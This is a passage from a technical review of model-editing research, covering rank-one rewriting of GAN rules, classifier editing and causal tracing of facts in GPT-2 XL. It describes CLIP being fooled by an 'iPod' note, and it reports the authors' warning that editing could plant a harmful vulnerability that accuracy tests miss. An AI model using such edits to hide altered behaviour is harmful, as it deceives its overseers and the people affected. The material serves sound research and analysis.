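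The table has three limitations. Judging by the equations that Bau and colleagues cite for the two training baselines, both minimise only the mismatch with the example and have no penalty for changing anything else, so their large side effects are unsurprising. Fine-tuning with such a penalty would probably have a better LPIPS score. Each edit also comes from one saved session with one set of brush strokes, so the table doesn't show how much the results vary between users. Finally, the generators ran with the "truncation trick", a common setting that pulls each picture towards the average one. This gives cleaner images but leaves out many of the unusual churches and faces on which an edit might fail.

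The direction constraint also can't fully explain the low LPIPS scores. Solving directly for Λ searches the same set of matrices, but its side effects are three to five times as large. Bau and colleagues don't explain this gap. Perhaps repeatedly discarding everything outside the allowed directions keeps the total change small, in which case part of the benefit comes from how the search runs rather than from the constraint.

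Without the extra marked regions, efficacy falls by about two points for spires and smiles and by about nine for trees.

### Removing watermarks

The church generator learned from its training photographs to put faint text, like the watermarks on stock photographs, across the middle or along the bottom of some pictures. Bau and colleagues used this flaw to compare their method with the older one of switching units off.

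They marked the text in ten generated images and found the 60 units that corresponded most closely to it. Then they zeroed either 30 or all 60 of these units. For the weight edit, they derived a single update direction from the same ten images. Their target was an image from which the older method, zeroing 30 units, had removed the watermark.

| Visible watermarks in 1,000 images | Middle | Bottom |
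|---|---|---|
| Unmodified generator | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units zeroed | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units zeroed | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one edit | 0 | 0 |

A change along a single direction removed text that remained after zeroing 30 units. This makes sense if "watermark" corresponds to a mixture of many units, each of which also has other functions. A change along one direction can remove a little of each unit's contribution, whereas zeroing removes all of it.

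But the difference between four marks and none is small. A generator that still put text at the bottom of one picture in 500 would produce no such text in about one of every seven samples of 1,000 pictures. The stronger argument for the edit is that it left the buildings almost unchanged, while zeroing 60 units began to distort them. However, Bau and colleagues support this only with sample images and give no LPIPS scores like those for the domes.

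### Reversing the link between windows and reflections

All the edits so far change what the generator draws in places that match the key. The kitchen experiment was more ambitious because it concerned a relationship between two distant parts of a picture. In a Progressive GAN trained on kitchens, adding a window to a wall makes reflections appear on shiny tabletops, and removing the window dims them. The network learned this connection from photographs.

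Bau and colleagues tried to reverse this connection, so that a window would make the table darker. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They generated 15 kitchens in two versions each, one with the window units switched on and one with them switched off.
2. A user marked the places far from the windows where the reflected light differed between the two versions.
3. They trained the weights of one layer to swap the two outcomes in the marked places, with dark reflections when there was a window and bright ones when there was none. After every ten steps, they reduced the accumulated change to rank one.

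They repeated the training for each layer separately and kept layer 6, which had the lowest remaining error. In their pictures from the edited generator, adding windows reduces the reflections, and removing windows brings the reflections back.

In MIT News' announcement of the work, *Rewriting the rules of machine-generated art* (2020), senior author Antonio Torralba says the result suggests that learned associations can be "not only located but reversed". The pictures support the claim that they can be reversed. If a change along one direction in one layer flips the relationship, that layer must play a part in it, and the relationship can't be spread so widely through the network that no small change would affect it.

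The evidence that Bau and colleagues had located the rule is weaker. A layer that only connects neighbouring cells can't by itself link a window to a table across the room, so other layers must carry at least part of the relationship. They also don't report how much worse the other layers did, and if layer 5 or 7 did nearly as well, there would be less reason to single out layer 6. In the other edits, the direction of the change comes from the marked keys and the key statistics C, which protects ordinary behaviour. In the kitchen edit, they learned the direction during training, and the procedure they describe doesn't use C. The experiment therefore shows that a rank-one change is enough to reverse the relationship, but it doesn't test the least-disturbance formula.

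This is the most interesting of the edits, but it is also demonstrated on only a few pictures. Unfortunately, the paper doesn't report how many new kitchens the reversal worked in or measure what else changed in them.

### Edits that worked only in part

Bau and colleagues write on the project's website that one rule corresponds to one "line of memory" that a user can rewrite freely. Some of their examples fit this only loosely. Removing the trees in front of buildings took ten directions. Removing glasses from faces took three directions. The lenses and frames mostly disappeared, but the side parts of some glasses remained, and so did the distortion that lenses cause in the face behind them.

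The leftovers resemble the chair legs that remained when GANPaint users erased chairs. The generator apparently draws the frame, the side parts and the bending of light from different features, even though a person thinks of glasses as one object. A user who marks the front of the glasses selects only some of those features. Extra directions can help, but Bau and colleagues give no rule for choosing how many to use, so it seems users have to find the number by trial and error.

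Other edits that the researchers attempted had no effect, and some rules appeared to be "edit-proof", according to MIT News. In his slides, Bau returns to the door in the sky, this time as a rule change. The context is the sky above a rooftop and the goal is a door, and he labels it a difficult case. Nobody published a list of the failures or how many edits the researchers tried. The published examples therefore show that the method can make many different edits, but not how likely a new one is to succeed.

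### CreativeGAN: edits without a user

Rashad, Ahmed and Nobari (2021) applied the method to product design in *CreativeGAN*. A generator trained on bicycles mostly draws ordinary ones because it learned to imitate its training data, but it occasionally produces an unusual frame or handlebar. The researchers wanted to make such unusual parts common without needing a person to choose what to copy, where to paste it, and which other places to mark.

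Their generator was a StyleGAN2 model trained on 4,775 bicycles that people had drawn on a design platform, plus images of separate parts. They replaced the user's choices as follows:

- To choose a bicycle, they generated 1,000 and scored each for novelty. The score is the average distance between the bicycle's features in an existing image classifier and those of the 50 most similar bicycles in the training data. They kept the 20 with the highest scores.
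- To choose what to copy, they computed a similar score for every pixel and used a segmentation network to divide the bicycle into seven parts, such as the frame, saddle and wheels. The part that overlapped most with the unusual pixels was the one to copy. They took the whole part, because this gave more realistic results than copying a fragment.
- To choose the context, they picked five generated bicycles at random and marked the same part on each.

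The weight edit was the same, except that it used 15 directions. They edited layer 6 for frames and layer 8 for handlebars because those layers gave the best-looking results.

Rashad and colleagues made seven edited generators and generated 10,000 bicycles with each. The average novelty score rose in all seven. They also ran a second, slower measure, which compares the structure of the images directly, on only 100 samples. It rose in six generators and fell in one of those edited to make new handlebars. In the sample images, new handlebars barely changed the rest of the bicycle, but new frames often came with slightly distorted wheels. One very unusual frame led to some bicycles with misshapen frames or no saddle.

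These failures point to a problem with the evaluation. The novelty score measures distance from ordinary bicycles, so some of the increase may come from damage, such as a bent wheel. Rashad and colleagues also used this score to choose the parts, so it isn't an independent test. They acknowledge that a creative design has to be useful as well as new, and that they did not model usefulness. A measure of realism, or of changes outside the copied part, would have helped. CreativeGAN does show that an automatic procedure can supply the copy, paste and context selections, and that the edit still carries over to new images.

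### Changing shapes instead of objects

Copying and pasting can replace an object with another that the generator can already draw. It is of little use to someone who wants cats with curled ears if no generated cat has them. Wang, Bau and Zhu (2022) addressed this problem in *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN*. A user drags a few points on a generated picture, and the program warps the image to match, for instance stretching a cat's ears into a rabbit's. After up to ten such examples, the program trains the generator to produce the warped versions itself.

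Wang and colleagues kept the idea of a low-rank change to one layer but dropped much of the rest of the 2020 method. In the 2020 edit, the change has the form Λ d^T, and d is fixed before the search begins. Wang and colleagues write the change as a product U V of two thin matrices and learn both, so training also chooses the directions. They use no key statistics or marked context regions. Their training minimises the LPIPS error between finished images, whereas the 2020 edit compares features inside the network.

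Ten examples would normally lead to overfitting, and at first they did. In StyleGAN generators, the early layers mostly determine shape and the later ones colour and texture, and each group can receive its own random input. To get more examples, Wang and colleagues kept each example's shape input and drew new texture inputs, which produced cats with the same outline but different fur. The user's original warp still applied to these cats, so the ten hand-made examples could yield an unlimited number of new ones.

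They tested eight warps on generators of cats, horses and houses, each with five examples held out from training, and included the 2020 method among the baselines. Each table cell gives the LPIPS distance from the user's warped picture inside the edited region, with the distance outside it in brackets. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Cats | Horses | Houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 method, rank 1 | 0.53 (0.10) | 0.52 (0.06) | 0.61 (0.16) |
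| 2020 method, rank 50 | 0.53 (0.11) | 0.51 (0.06) | 0.58 (0.20) |
| One layer, rank 50, without new textures | 0.35 (0.12) | 0.37 (0.12) | 0.39 (0.14) |
| One layer, rank 50, with new textures | 0.30 (0.08) | 0.30 (0.05) | 0.37 (0.11) |
| All weights, without new textures | 0.40 (0.08) | 0.43 (0.08) | 0.50 (0.15) |
| All weights, with new textures | 0.28 (0.07) | 0.25 (0.06) | 0.36 (0.11) |

The 2020 method left the rest of the picture mostly alone but did not change the shapes. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its training objective, which is designed for copying and pasting. But according to their appendix, they trained this baseline to reproduce the edited samples, so the objective can't fully explain the failure. Fifty directions did hardly better than one, which suggests that the number of directions wasn't the obstacle either. The choice of directions is a more likely cause. The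 features that mark a cat's ear determine where the layer acts, but they may not be the ones that have to change for the ear to bend.

The central argument of the 2020 work is that an edit generalises because it can change so little. The results without the added textures fit this argument, since the rank-50 change matches the user's warps better than training all the weights does. With the added textures, training all the weights is the best method inside the edited region for all three generators, and about as good as the low-rank change outside it. Restricting the weights and supplying more varied examples apparently both reduce overfitting. Wang and colleagues conclude that updating few weights is no longer necessary to prevent it. They still prefer to do so because a rank-50 change takes up 0.6 megabytes, compared with about 60 for a full set of weights.

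Small files are practical because users can combine them. If one edit gives cats a rabbit's face and another curls their ears, adding both weight changes to the original generator produces cats with rabbit faces and curly ears. A slider sets the strength of each change. Wang and colleagues were surprised that this worked so smoothly for shapes the generator had never drawn. The evidence is sample pictures, as with the stacked church edits.

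Training takes 20 to 40 minutes, far longer than the eight seconds for a hat. The method also does poorly on some edits that are easy with copying and pasting. When Wang and colleagues tried to add a star to cats' foreheads, it appeared in the right place but was blurred. When they tried to give houses hourglass-shaped windows, only a few windows changed, possibly because windows vary so much in style.

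Wang and colleagues also tried to warp only the left ear of each cat, but the edited generator could not do it. They then hid the right half of every training picture, so the training contained no information about right ears. The new generator still changed both ears. They attribute this to a bias towards symmetry in the original model. It also fits how a convolutional layer works, since the same weights draw both ears. An edit can treat the ears differently only if their features differ in a way that the changed weights can use.

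## Editing a classifier: snowy roads, the word "iPod" and wooden wheels

Researchers can count how many of a classifier's answers an edit corrects and how many it makes wrong, because every test photograph, unlike a generated image of a church, has a correct label. Santurkar and colleagues made these counts for the 2020 update in *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules*. Bau and Torralba worked on both projects, and according to the notes to the classifier code, parts of it derive from the code for the GAN edits.

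The errors they wanted to fix come from patterns a classifier learns in training. If most cars in the training photographs are on roads, the network may use the road as evidence for "car" and do worse on cars in snow. The usual remedy is to fine-tune the network on photographs of cars in snow. These can be hard to find, and it is difficult to predict how far the extra training will generalize. A network fine-tuned on cars with wooden wheels may still fail on a scooter with wooden wheels.

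### A familiar value for an unfamiliar key

To make the network treat wooden wheels like ordinary ones, the user starts with a photograph of a car, marks the wheel, and makes a copy in which the wheel is wooden. This pair of images is called an exemplar. The classifier processes both images up to a chosen layer. The layer's inputs at the wooden wheel are the keys, and its outputs at the same location in the original photograph are the values. The constrained update from the GAN work then changes the layer's weights so that it produces roughly the same output for the wooden wheel as for the ordinary one. The later layers don't need to change because they now receive the features of a wheel. If there are several exemplars, a single update uses the marked locations from all of them.

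The dome edit took its key from something the generator drew all the time and gave it a new value that put a tree in its place, whereas the classifier edit takes its key from the unfamiliar thing and its value from the familiar one. The algebra is the same, and it works best with unusual keys like these. But it protects rare things poorly, so if snow now returns the value of road, the images most at risk are others containing snow, such as photographs of skis.

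The edit uses no class labels. The exemplar specifies only that two regions should give the same output, so nobody needs to know that the picture shows a car. Fine-tuning on the altered picture does need the label "car", and it favors any change that raises the score for "car". One such change is to treat wooden wheels as evidence for cars, which would make the classifier more likely to get the scooter wrong.

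The phrase "rewriting prediction rules" is therefore slightly imprecise, because the edit changes what counts as a road and leaves the link between roads and cars in the later layers unchanged.

(As Santurkar and colleagues write the formula, the main direction comes from the raw keys and they multiply it by C^-1 afterwards, whereas Bau and colleagues whitened the keys first. For a single key the result is the same. For the two marked keys in the earlier example, it would be proportional to (0.5, 1.56) instead of (0.5, 1.62). Since the two projects share code, this may just be a simplified description.)

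The method needed adapting for ResNet, the other type of classifier in the study. VGG16 passes features through one layer after another, but ResNet has skip connections, which add each block's input to the output of its layers. If someone edits a layer in the middle of a block, the skip connection still carries the original features of the wooden wheel to the sum at the end, which can weaken or cancel the edit. Santurkar and colleagues therefore edited only the last layer of a block and treated the sum as that layer's output. The edited layer then has to compensate for whatever arrives through the skip connection, so that the total matches the value for an ordinary wheel.

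### Vehicles on snow

In the first real test, the researchers used a VGG16 they had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The model classified 73.70% of the test images correctly. The researchers wanted it to recognise vehicles and related objects on snowy roads.

For the exemplar, they took an ImageNet photograph of a police van, marked the road by hand, and pasted a snow texture over it. The keys came from the snow and the values from the road. They then searched Flickr for photographs of seven other classes on snow: racing cars, army tanks, fire trucks, car wheels, traffic lights, school buses and motor scooters. They kept those that clearly showed both the object and a snowy road, about 20 for each class except traffic lights, for which they found only nine.

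Before the edit, the network labelled a scooter in the snow "snowmobile" and a traffic light "snowplow", but afterwards it labelled both correctly. Santurkar and colleagues show the accuracy for each class in a bar chart, without giving the values. In the chart, the edit improved accuracy on several classes, while fine-tuning on the same exemplar improved none, whether they trained only the edited layer or also the layers after it.

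None of the test photographs showed a police van or synthetic snow, so the edit did carry over to new classes and to real snow. How much it helped is less certain, because with 20 photographs in a class, one changed answer moves the accuracy by five points, and by eleven in the smaller traffic light class. The researchers took the layer, the learning rate and the number of steps from their larger synthetic study instead of tuning them on these photographs, which is a common way to inflate results on a small test.

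They also checked the images that C protects least. A segmentation network found snow in 246 of the 50,000 ImageNet test images. The classifier's accuracy on these images fell from 92.27% before the edit to 91.05% after it, a net loss of three images. The loss is small, but the paper doesn't say which classes it came from. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so if all three came from one class, its accuracy would have dropped by six points. "Snowplow" is the most worrying class, because the edit makes snow count for less and several of the errors it corrected were images wrongly classified as snowplows. A separate result for real snowplows would have been useful.

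### A paper reading "iPod"

In the second case, the aim was to make a model ignore a written word. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the possible categories, without any training on those categories (zero-shot classification). Goh and colleagues had shown in 2021 that a typographic attack can fool it. If someone sticks a piece of paper reading "iPod" on an object, CLIP classifies the object as an iPod.

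Santurkar and colleagues reproduced this with six household objects: a teapot, a mug, a flower pot, a roll of toilet paper, a vase and a wine bottle. They used a smartphone to photograph each object against a plain background, first on its own, then with a handwritten "iPod" note attached, and then with a blank piece of paper as a control. The ResNet-50 version of CLIP recognised all six objects with the blank paper but labelled all six "iPod" with the note. This shows that the word caused the errors, not the paper covering part of the object.

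The edit took its keys from the word and its values from a blank patch in the same place. The researchers made one edit using a photograph of the teapot with the handwritten note as the exemplar, and a separate edit using an ImageNet picture of a can opener with the word "iPod" pasted on in type. Each edit corrected all the errors. The can opener is the more convincing exemplar because that edit used neither the handwriting nor any object from the test photographs, whereas the teapot was one of the six test objects.

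The appendix shows what each method did to the six attacked photographs after training on one exemplar, with "teapot" as the label for fine-tuning:

| Object with the "iPod" note | Edit | Fine-tuning one layer | Fine-tuning that layer and all later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot | teapot | teapot | teapot |
| Mug | mug | iPod | mug |
| Flower pot | flower pot | flower pot | flower pot |
| Toilet paper | toilet paper | iPod | toilet paper |
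| Vase | vase | iPod | teapot |
| Wine bottle | wine bottle | wine bottle | wine bottle |

The broader fine-tuning got five out of six right, nearly matching the edit. Its one error came from training on a label, which had taught the network to associate the note with teapots, so it labelled the vase a teapot. This fine-tuning also clearly lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs of iPods, whereas the edit had no large effect on accuracy for clean images. The fine-tuning worked only with carefully chosen settings. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may correct many of the errors just by shifting how readily the model predicts each class, which would explain the lower accuracy on real iPods.

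A test on six photographs, with one word and plain backgrounds, shows that the edit can work but not how reliably. The paper doesn't report whether other words still misled the edited model, so it's unclear whether the edit removed the influence of "iPod" or of written labels in general. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) used a different editing method on another CLIP model and tested it on 180 images. Accuracy under real typographic attacks rose from 54% to 86%, which suggests that a complete fix is harder to get outside a small test.

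### Thousands of restyled photographs

Collecting photographs by hand limits how many edits one can test, so the researchers built a pipeline that produces test cases automatically. A segmentation network finds a concept, such as wheels or grass, in a photograph. A style-transfer network then repaints only that region with a chosen texture, making the wheels wooden or the grass snowy.

They used two segmentation networks, one covering 182 concepts and the other 1,230. The eight styles were black and white, floral, autumn colours, furry, graffiti, gravel, snow and wooden. They tested four classifiers: a VGG16 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and a VGG16 and a ResNet-18 trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs.

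The same pipeline can show which edits a classifier needs. Repainting the grass lowered one network's accuracy on croquet balls by 25% but made no difference for collies. The network also relied on dresses to recognise grooms, on roads to recognise racing cars, and on people to recognise tench, a kind of fish (presumably because anglers hold them up for the camera). The researchers used these results to find the road-dependent classes for their snow test.

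For each combination of a concept and a style, they picked a class at random and took 3 or 10 exemplars from it. For wooden wheels, these might all be cars. They used the other restyled images containing the concept, including those from other classes, for validation and testing. Each style came in three textures. They used one for the exemplars and the other two to test whether the edit also worked for, say, a different kind of wood.

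They scored each method by the share of errors it corrected:

errors corrected = (errors before the edit − errors after it) / errors before the edit

The score counts only images that the network classified correctly before the restyling, since an edit for wooden wheels can't be expected to fix other mistakes. If the new texture causes 40 errors and 30 remain after the edit, the score is 25%. A perfect method gets 100%, and one that causes more errors than it fixes gets a negative score, such as −25% if the 40 errors become 50.

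An edit could also score well by wrecking the network's behaviour on other images. To rule this out, Santurkar and colleagues considered only settings that lowered accuracy on the ordinary test set by at most 0.25%, and made no edit if no setting met this limit. They report that the exact limit made little difference to the results. On ImageNet, a 0.25% drop is equivalent to about 125 of the 50,000 test images. This is a strict limit on average accuracy, but it doesn't protect any particular class, because each class has only 50 test images.

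For the class that supplied the exemplars, both editing and fine-tuning corrected a good share of the errors, including those with the unseen textures. In the other classes, editing often reduced errors by more than 20 percentage points, even with only three exemplars, while fine-tuning usually caused more errors than it fixed. Fine-tuning often did worse on those classes when it was given more exemplars or allowed a larger loss of accuracy.

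One case, in which snow replaced grass in images given to the ImageNet VGG16, shows the gains and losses separately. The exemplars all showed English springers, a breed of spaniel.

| Share of test images | Error corrected | No change | New error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 32.89% | 59.87% | 7.24% |
| Fine-tuning | 3.12% | 85.63% | 11.25% |

The edit corrected between four and five images for every new error. Fine-tuning caused more than three new errors for every one it corrected.

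The exemplars suggest one reason for the difference. Of the five restyled spaniels shown for this case, the network had misclassified only one. Fine-tuning learns little from images the network already labels correctly. The edit instead compares features, which can differ between grass and snow even when the label is the same, so a correctly classified spaniel can still help the network classify a croquet ball.

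The figure of 20 points refers to the share of errors corrected, not to overall accuracy. A score of 20% means that the edit corrected one in five of the errors caused by the new texture. This is clearly better than fine-tuning, but far from the complete success with the "iPod" notes. It also falls short of the intended result, in which the classifier would treat every wooden wheel as an ordinary wheel.

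### What made the edits work

The researchers had labels to score against, so they could vary one part of the method at a time, which is difficult when people have to judge pictures of churches.

Without the restriction to rank one, the edit corrected far fewer errors, both in the exemplars' class and in other classes. Santurkar and colleagues conclude that the restriction prevents overfitting to the few exemplars. The result agrees with the dome edits, but this comparison is more reliable because it covers many concepts and styles instead of one saved session.

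However, it doesn't show that the particular direction matters. In *Edit at your own risk*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tried a simpler method that limits the rank of the update without using the associative-memory derivation. They concluded that some of rewriting's effectiveness comes simply from the low rank. So the key statistics may contribute less than the theory suggests, at least for classifiers.

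In the GAN work, Bau and colleagues set new values only where the pasted object went, but Santurkar and colleagues found that editing a classifier worked better when they included every cell of the image. Outside the wheel, the two pictures in an exemplar are identical, so the additional pairs mostly require the layer to keep its present output. Santurkar and colleagues suspect that this limits unwanted changes. Including every cell may also help because each cell in a classifier's late layers depends on a large part of the picture. A wooden wheel can therefore alter the features of the car around it, and matching the whole image would correct those too.

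Both real cases used this whole-image version. In *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, Kim and Do (2025) criticize earlier methods for often needing an object mask. That criticism only partly applies here, because the update itself can work without a mask, though someone still has to find the road in the picture before covering it with snow.

Editing also worked better in later layers. For the snow and graffiti styles on the ImageNet VGG16, the share of errors corrected rose steadily with depth, both in the exemplars' class and in other classes. Fine-tuning later layers also helped the exemplars' class, but it tended to do more harm elsewhere. In the generators, by contrast, the measured edits were in layers around the middle.

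What the layers represent may explain these findings. A generator goes from a rough layout to pixels, while a classifier goes from pixels to objects. In the unit experiments, object features appeared in the middle of a generator but towards the end of a classifier. In a classifier's early layer, snow may have nearly the same features as a cloud or a white wall, so an edit there couldn't change one without changing the others. This explanation is plausible, but Santurkar and colleagues don't test it.

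More exemplars generally improved the edit's results in all classes, whereas they improved fine-tuning's results only in the class they came from, and less consistently. An edit took a little over a minute on one graphics card, so most of the effort in using ten exemplars is making them.

### How much the benchmark can support

The synthetic images are the obvious weakness. Style transfer changes the texture of a road, but real snow also lies on the vehicles, hides their outlines and changes the light. At least one edit also works on Flickr photographs of real snow, but there is no such check for wooden wheels or furry tables.

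The choice of concepts also favours cases where an edit can help. A concept had to affect at least three classes, appear in at least 20% of each class's test images, and lower accuracy on those images by at least 15% when restyled. The researchers then removed unsuitable cases by hand, such as those where the concept was the object being classified. This is reasonable, since restyling a dog as graffiti can remove the details that distinguish a terrier from a poodle. But it means the benchmark mostly covers backgrounds and accompanying objects, and doesn't test whether the method can change how a network recognises the main object. In one breakdown for the ImageNet VGG16, the larger segmentation vocabulary contributed only six concepts: baby, jacket, plate, shirt, trousers and wheel.

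For every pair of concept and style, Santurkar and colleagues chose the layer, learning rate and number of steps that worked best on a validation set. This set contained 30% of the restyled images, with their labels, and included the other classes. Someone with only three exemplars couldn't tune the method this way, so the share of errors corrected is probably higher than such a user would get. The comparison with fine-tuning is still fair, because fine-tuning had the same advantage. The two real cases don't have this problem, because their settings were fixed beforehand, but their test sets are very small.

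The cap on lost accuracy may also understate the damage in use, because it covers only clean test images. Brown and colleagues repeated the restyling edits and then tested the networks on ImageNet images with added corruption, such as blur. The edited networks were less accurate on these than the originals, by an amount that depended on the method and the layer. Edits to two different layers could work about equally well and still leave the network with different accuracy on the corrupted images.

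Brown and colleagues also found that the edits themselves worked less well on corrupted images. This result is harder to interpret because nearly any classifier does worse on blurred pictures, and they compared the edited network with itself on clean pictures, not with the unedited network on blurred ones.

The method leaves the choice of edit to the user. In the MIT thesis *Rewriting the Rules of a Classifier*, co-author Elango (2021) argues that the method reduces the need for domain knowledge because the edits follow from rules that people would construct anyway. The later paper states more cautiously that editing requires both manual work and domain expertise. The snow edit supports the cautious view, because even a rule that sounds like common sense, "treat snow as road", would be a mistake for a network that has to recognise things by the snow around them. The update cannot restrict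 the change to vehicles. The researchers' blog post, *Editing a Classifier*, lists this as an open question, along with how to edit several rules at once.

They also warn that direct control over a network's rules could make it easier to plant a vulnerability, for instance by changing how a model treats a particular group of people. In the benchmark, an edit based on three pictures can change the treatment of a concept across many classes while lowering overall accuracy by at most 0.25%, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss a harmful edit as well.

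## Locating factual recall in GPT by causal tracing

Anyone who wants to overwrite a fact in a language model first has to choose a layer. For the generators, Bau and colleagues had chosen layers by testing how well small patches of features draw on their own, which isn't an option with text. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, instead looked for the internal states that lead a model to complete a factual sentence correctly. They call their technique causal tracing. (They later renamed the paper *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, and the main averages below come from that version.)

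### The parts of a transformer

A GPT model is a transformer network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and then revises these lists in a series of layers. The list for one token after one layer is a hidden state. GPT-2 XL, the main model in the study, has about 1.6 billion weights and 48 layers, so a prompt of seven tokens produces 7 × 48 = 336 hidden states.

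Each layer adds two contributions to the state of every token:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other tokens, but only from earlier ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's numbers z by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to the result, and multiplies by a second matrix:

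MLP output = W_proj σ(W_fc z)

Each layer has its own two matrices and uses them for every token, much as a convolution uses the same weights at every cell.

The model's prediction comes from the final state of the last token. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the last token is "downtown", so attention has to carry any information about the Space Needle forward to it. The states at "Needle" can't depend on the words that follow, so they would be the same if the sentence continued "was designed by". If they contain information about Seattle, the model produced it without any sign that the sentence would be about a location.

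### Three runs of one sentence

Causal tracing runs the same prompt through the model in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model still receives "is in downtown" intact, but "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
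3. In the restored run, they add the noise again, then overwrite one hidden state with its saved value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

They repeat the third run for every token and every layer. If restoring a single state makes "Seattle" likely again, that state contains enough information to recover the answer despite the noise in the states around it.

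Two differences in probability summarise the result:

total effect = P(Seattle, clean run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

indirect effect = P(Seattle, restored run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

In an invented example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 60% in the clean run and 5% in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 55 percentage points. Restoring a middle-layer state at "Needle" raises the corrupted run's probability to 35%, so the indirect effect of that state is 30 points. Restoring a state at "is" raises it only to 7%, an indirect effect of 2 points.

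The indirect effects of different states don't add up to the total effect. A state in layer 15 feeds into the state in layer 16, so restoring either one brings back much of the same information. Restoring the final state of the last token always recovers the total effect, because the prediction comes from that state.

Meng and colleagues also tried replacing the subject instead of adding noise. GPT-2 XL predicts soccer for the footballer Megan Rapinoe and basketball for Shaquille O'Neal. Copying a single hidden state from Rapinoe's sentence into O'Neal's could change the predicted sport to soccer. This is a useful check on the noise experiments because O'Neal's sentence was undamaged. The copied state had nothing to repair, so it must have contained something specific to Rapinoe.

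### Two places where restoration works

For the main experiment, Meng and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. They counted a completion as correct if it contained the right answer before any other capitalised word. They drew the noise ten times for each prompt. It lowered the average probability of the right token from 27.0% to about 8.5%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

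Restoring a state had a strong effect in two places. One was in the late layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, because the prediction comes from there. The other was at the last token of the subject, where the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 points in layer 15, counting from 0. Restoring a single state many tokens and layers before the prediction could therefore recover nearly half of the total effect.

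(The appendix doesn't quite agree with this peak. It puts the average probability after restoring layer 15 at 15.0%, which would be an effect of only 6.5 points. It gives the same 15.0% for an MLP experiment in which the effect really was about that size, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

The average doesn't show how much the results vary between facts. When the researchers chose the most effective state at the subject's last token separately for each prompt, restoring it raised the average probability to 19.5%, recovering about 11 of the lost percentage points. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the highest of 48 measurements partly reflects chance variation.

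The important token sometimes comes before the last one in the subject's name. The decisive token was "Windows" when the model predicted the maker of Windows Media Player, and "Mitsubishi" when it predicted the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric. When it predicted where Madame de Montesson died, most of the effect came from "Madame".

In the last example, the French title is a good clue that the woman died in France, so a model could guess correctly without having stored anything about her. Because such a guess would count as a correct completion, some of the 1,000 traces may show where the model picks up a clue rather than where it recalls a fact.

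The pattern was similar in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. The main difference was that attention in the first few layers mattered more at the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues suggest that a model with fewer layers has to gather the parts of a name more quickly.

### MLPs or attention

A hidden state is the sum of everything earlier layers added, so the effect of restoring it doesn't show which layers the information came from. To find out, Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. Restoring a single output usually did almost nothing, so they restored outputs from ten consecutive layers at once.

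At the subject's last token, the effect of the MLP outputs peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Its effect there was strongest around layer 32, where restoring ten attention outputs raised the average probability to 16.5%, a gain of about 8 points.

The comparison between MLPs and attention is fair because both used windows of ten layers. But each window covers about a fifth of the model, so the experiment can identify only a broad band of layers, not a single layer.

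The researchers also tested whether the MLPs process the information or only pass it on. They restored one hidden state at the subject's last token as before, but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run. Freezing should remove the state's effect if MLPs still need to process it before it can affect the answer, and should make little difference if they have already done so.

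States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of it. This suggests that the MLPs in between turn a representation of the subject into something that helps determine the answer.

The test probably exaggerates the contrast, though, because many more frozen MLPs follow an early layer than a late one, and each adds its output from the run with the damaged subject. Restoring an early layer would therefore likely lose some of its effect wherever the important computation took place. It is more informative that the change happens in the middle layers, where restoring MLP outputs also worked best.

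### The localised factual association hypothesis

From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesised that the middle-layer MLPs receive a representation of the subject at its last token and output properties the model has memorised about it. These outputs would add up over several layers, and attention in the later layers would copy the result to the end of the prompt. In the example, the MLPs would add "is in Seattle" to the state at "Needle". They would also add other facts about the tower, because the model has not yet read the question at that point.

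Meng and colleagues hypothesize that factual recall happens in the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Earlier research had found that swapping the order of transformer layers often changes little, so they propose that any of these layers could store any given fact equally well.

The traces show that MLP outputs at the subject's last token matter for the answer, but not that the weights of those MLPs contain the fact. The middle MLPs might only combine "Space" and "Needle" into a representation of one building, which later layers use to look up the city. Restoring the MLP outputs would bring back "Seattle" in that case too.

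Bau had faced the same gap between activations and weights in the work on image models. The obvious next step for GPT was to change an MLP's weights and see whether the fact changed. Later work questioned whether causal tracing predicts where such edits succeed.

### Causal mediation analysis

Causal tracing is an adaptation of causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cause into the part that passes through some intermediate step and the part that doesn't. Meng and colleagues credit Judea Pearl's 2001 work and later applications of the analysis to language models. In Pearl's example, a drug for a disease gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The aspirin is the mediator. The drug's effect through the aspirin is indirect, and the rest of its effect is direct.

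Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated parts of a language model as mediators between its input and its output. They measured gender bias in sentences such as "The nurse said that" by dividing the probability of "he" by that of "she". The model gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the relative change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

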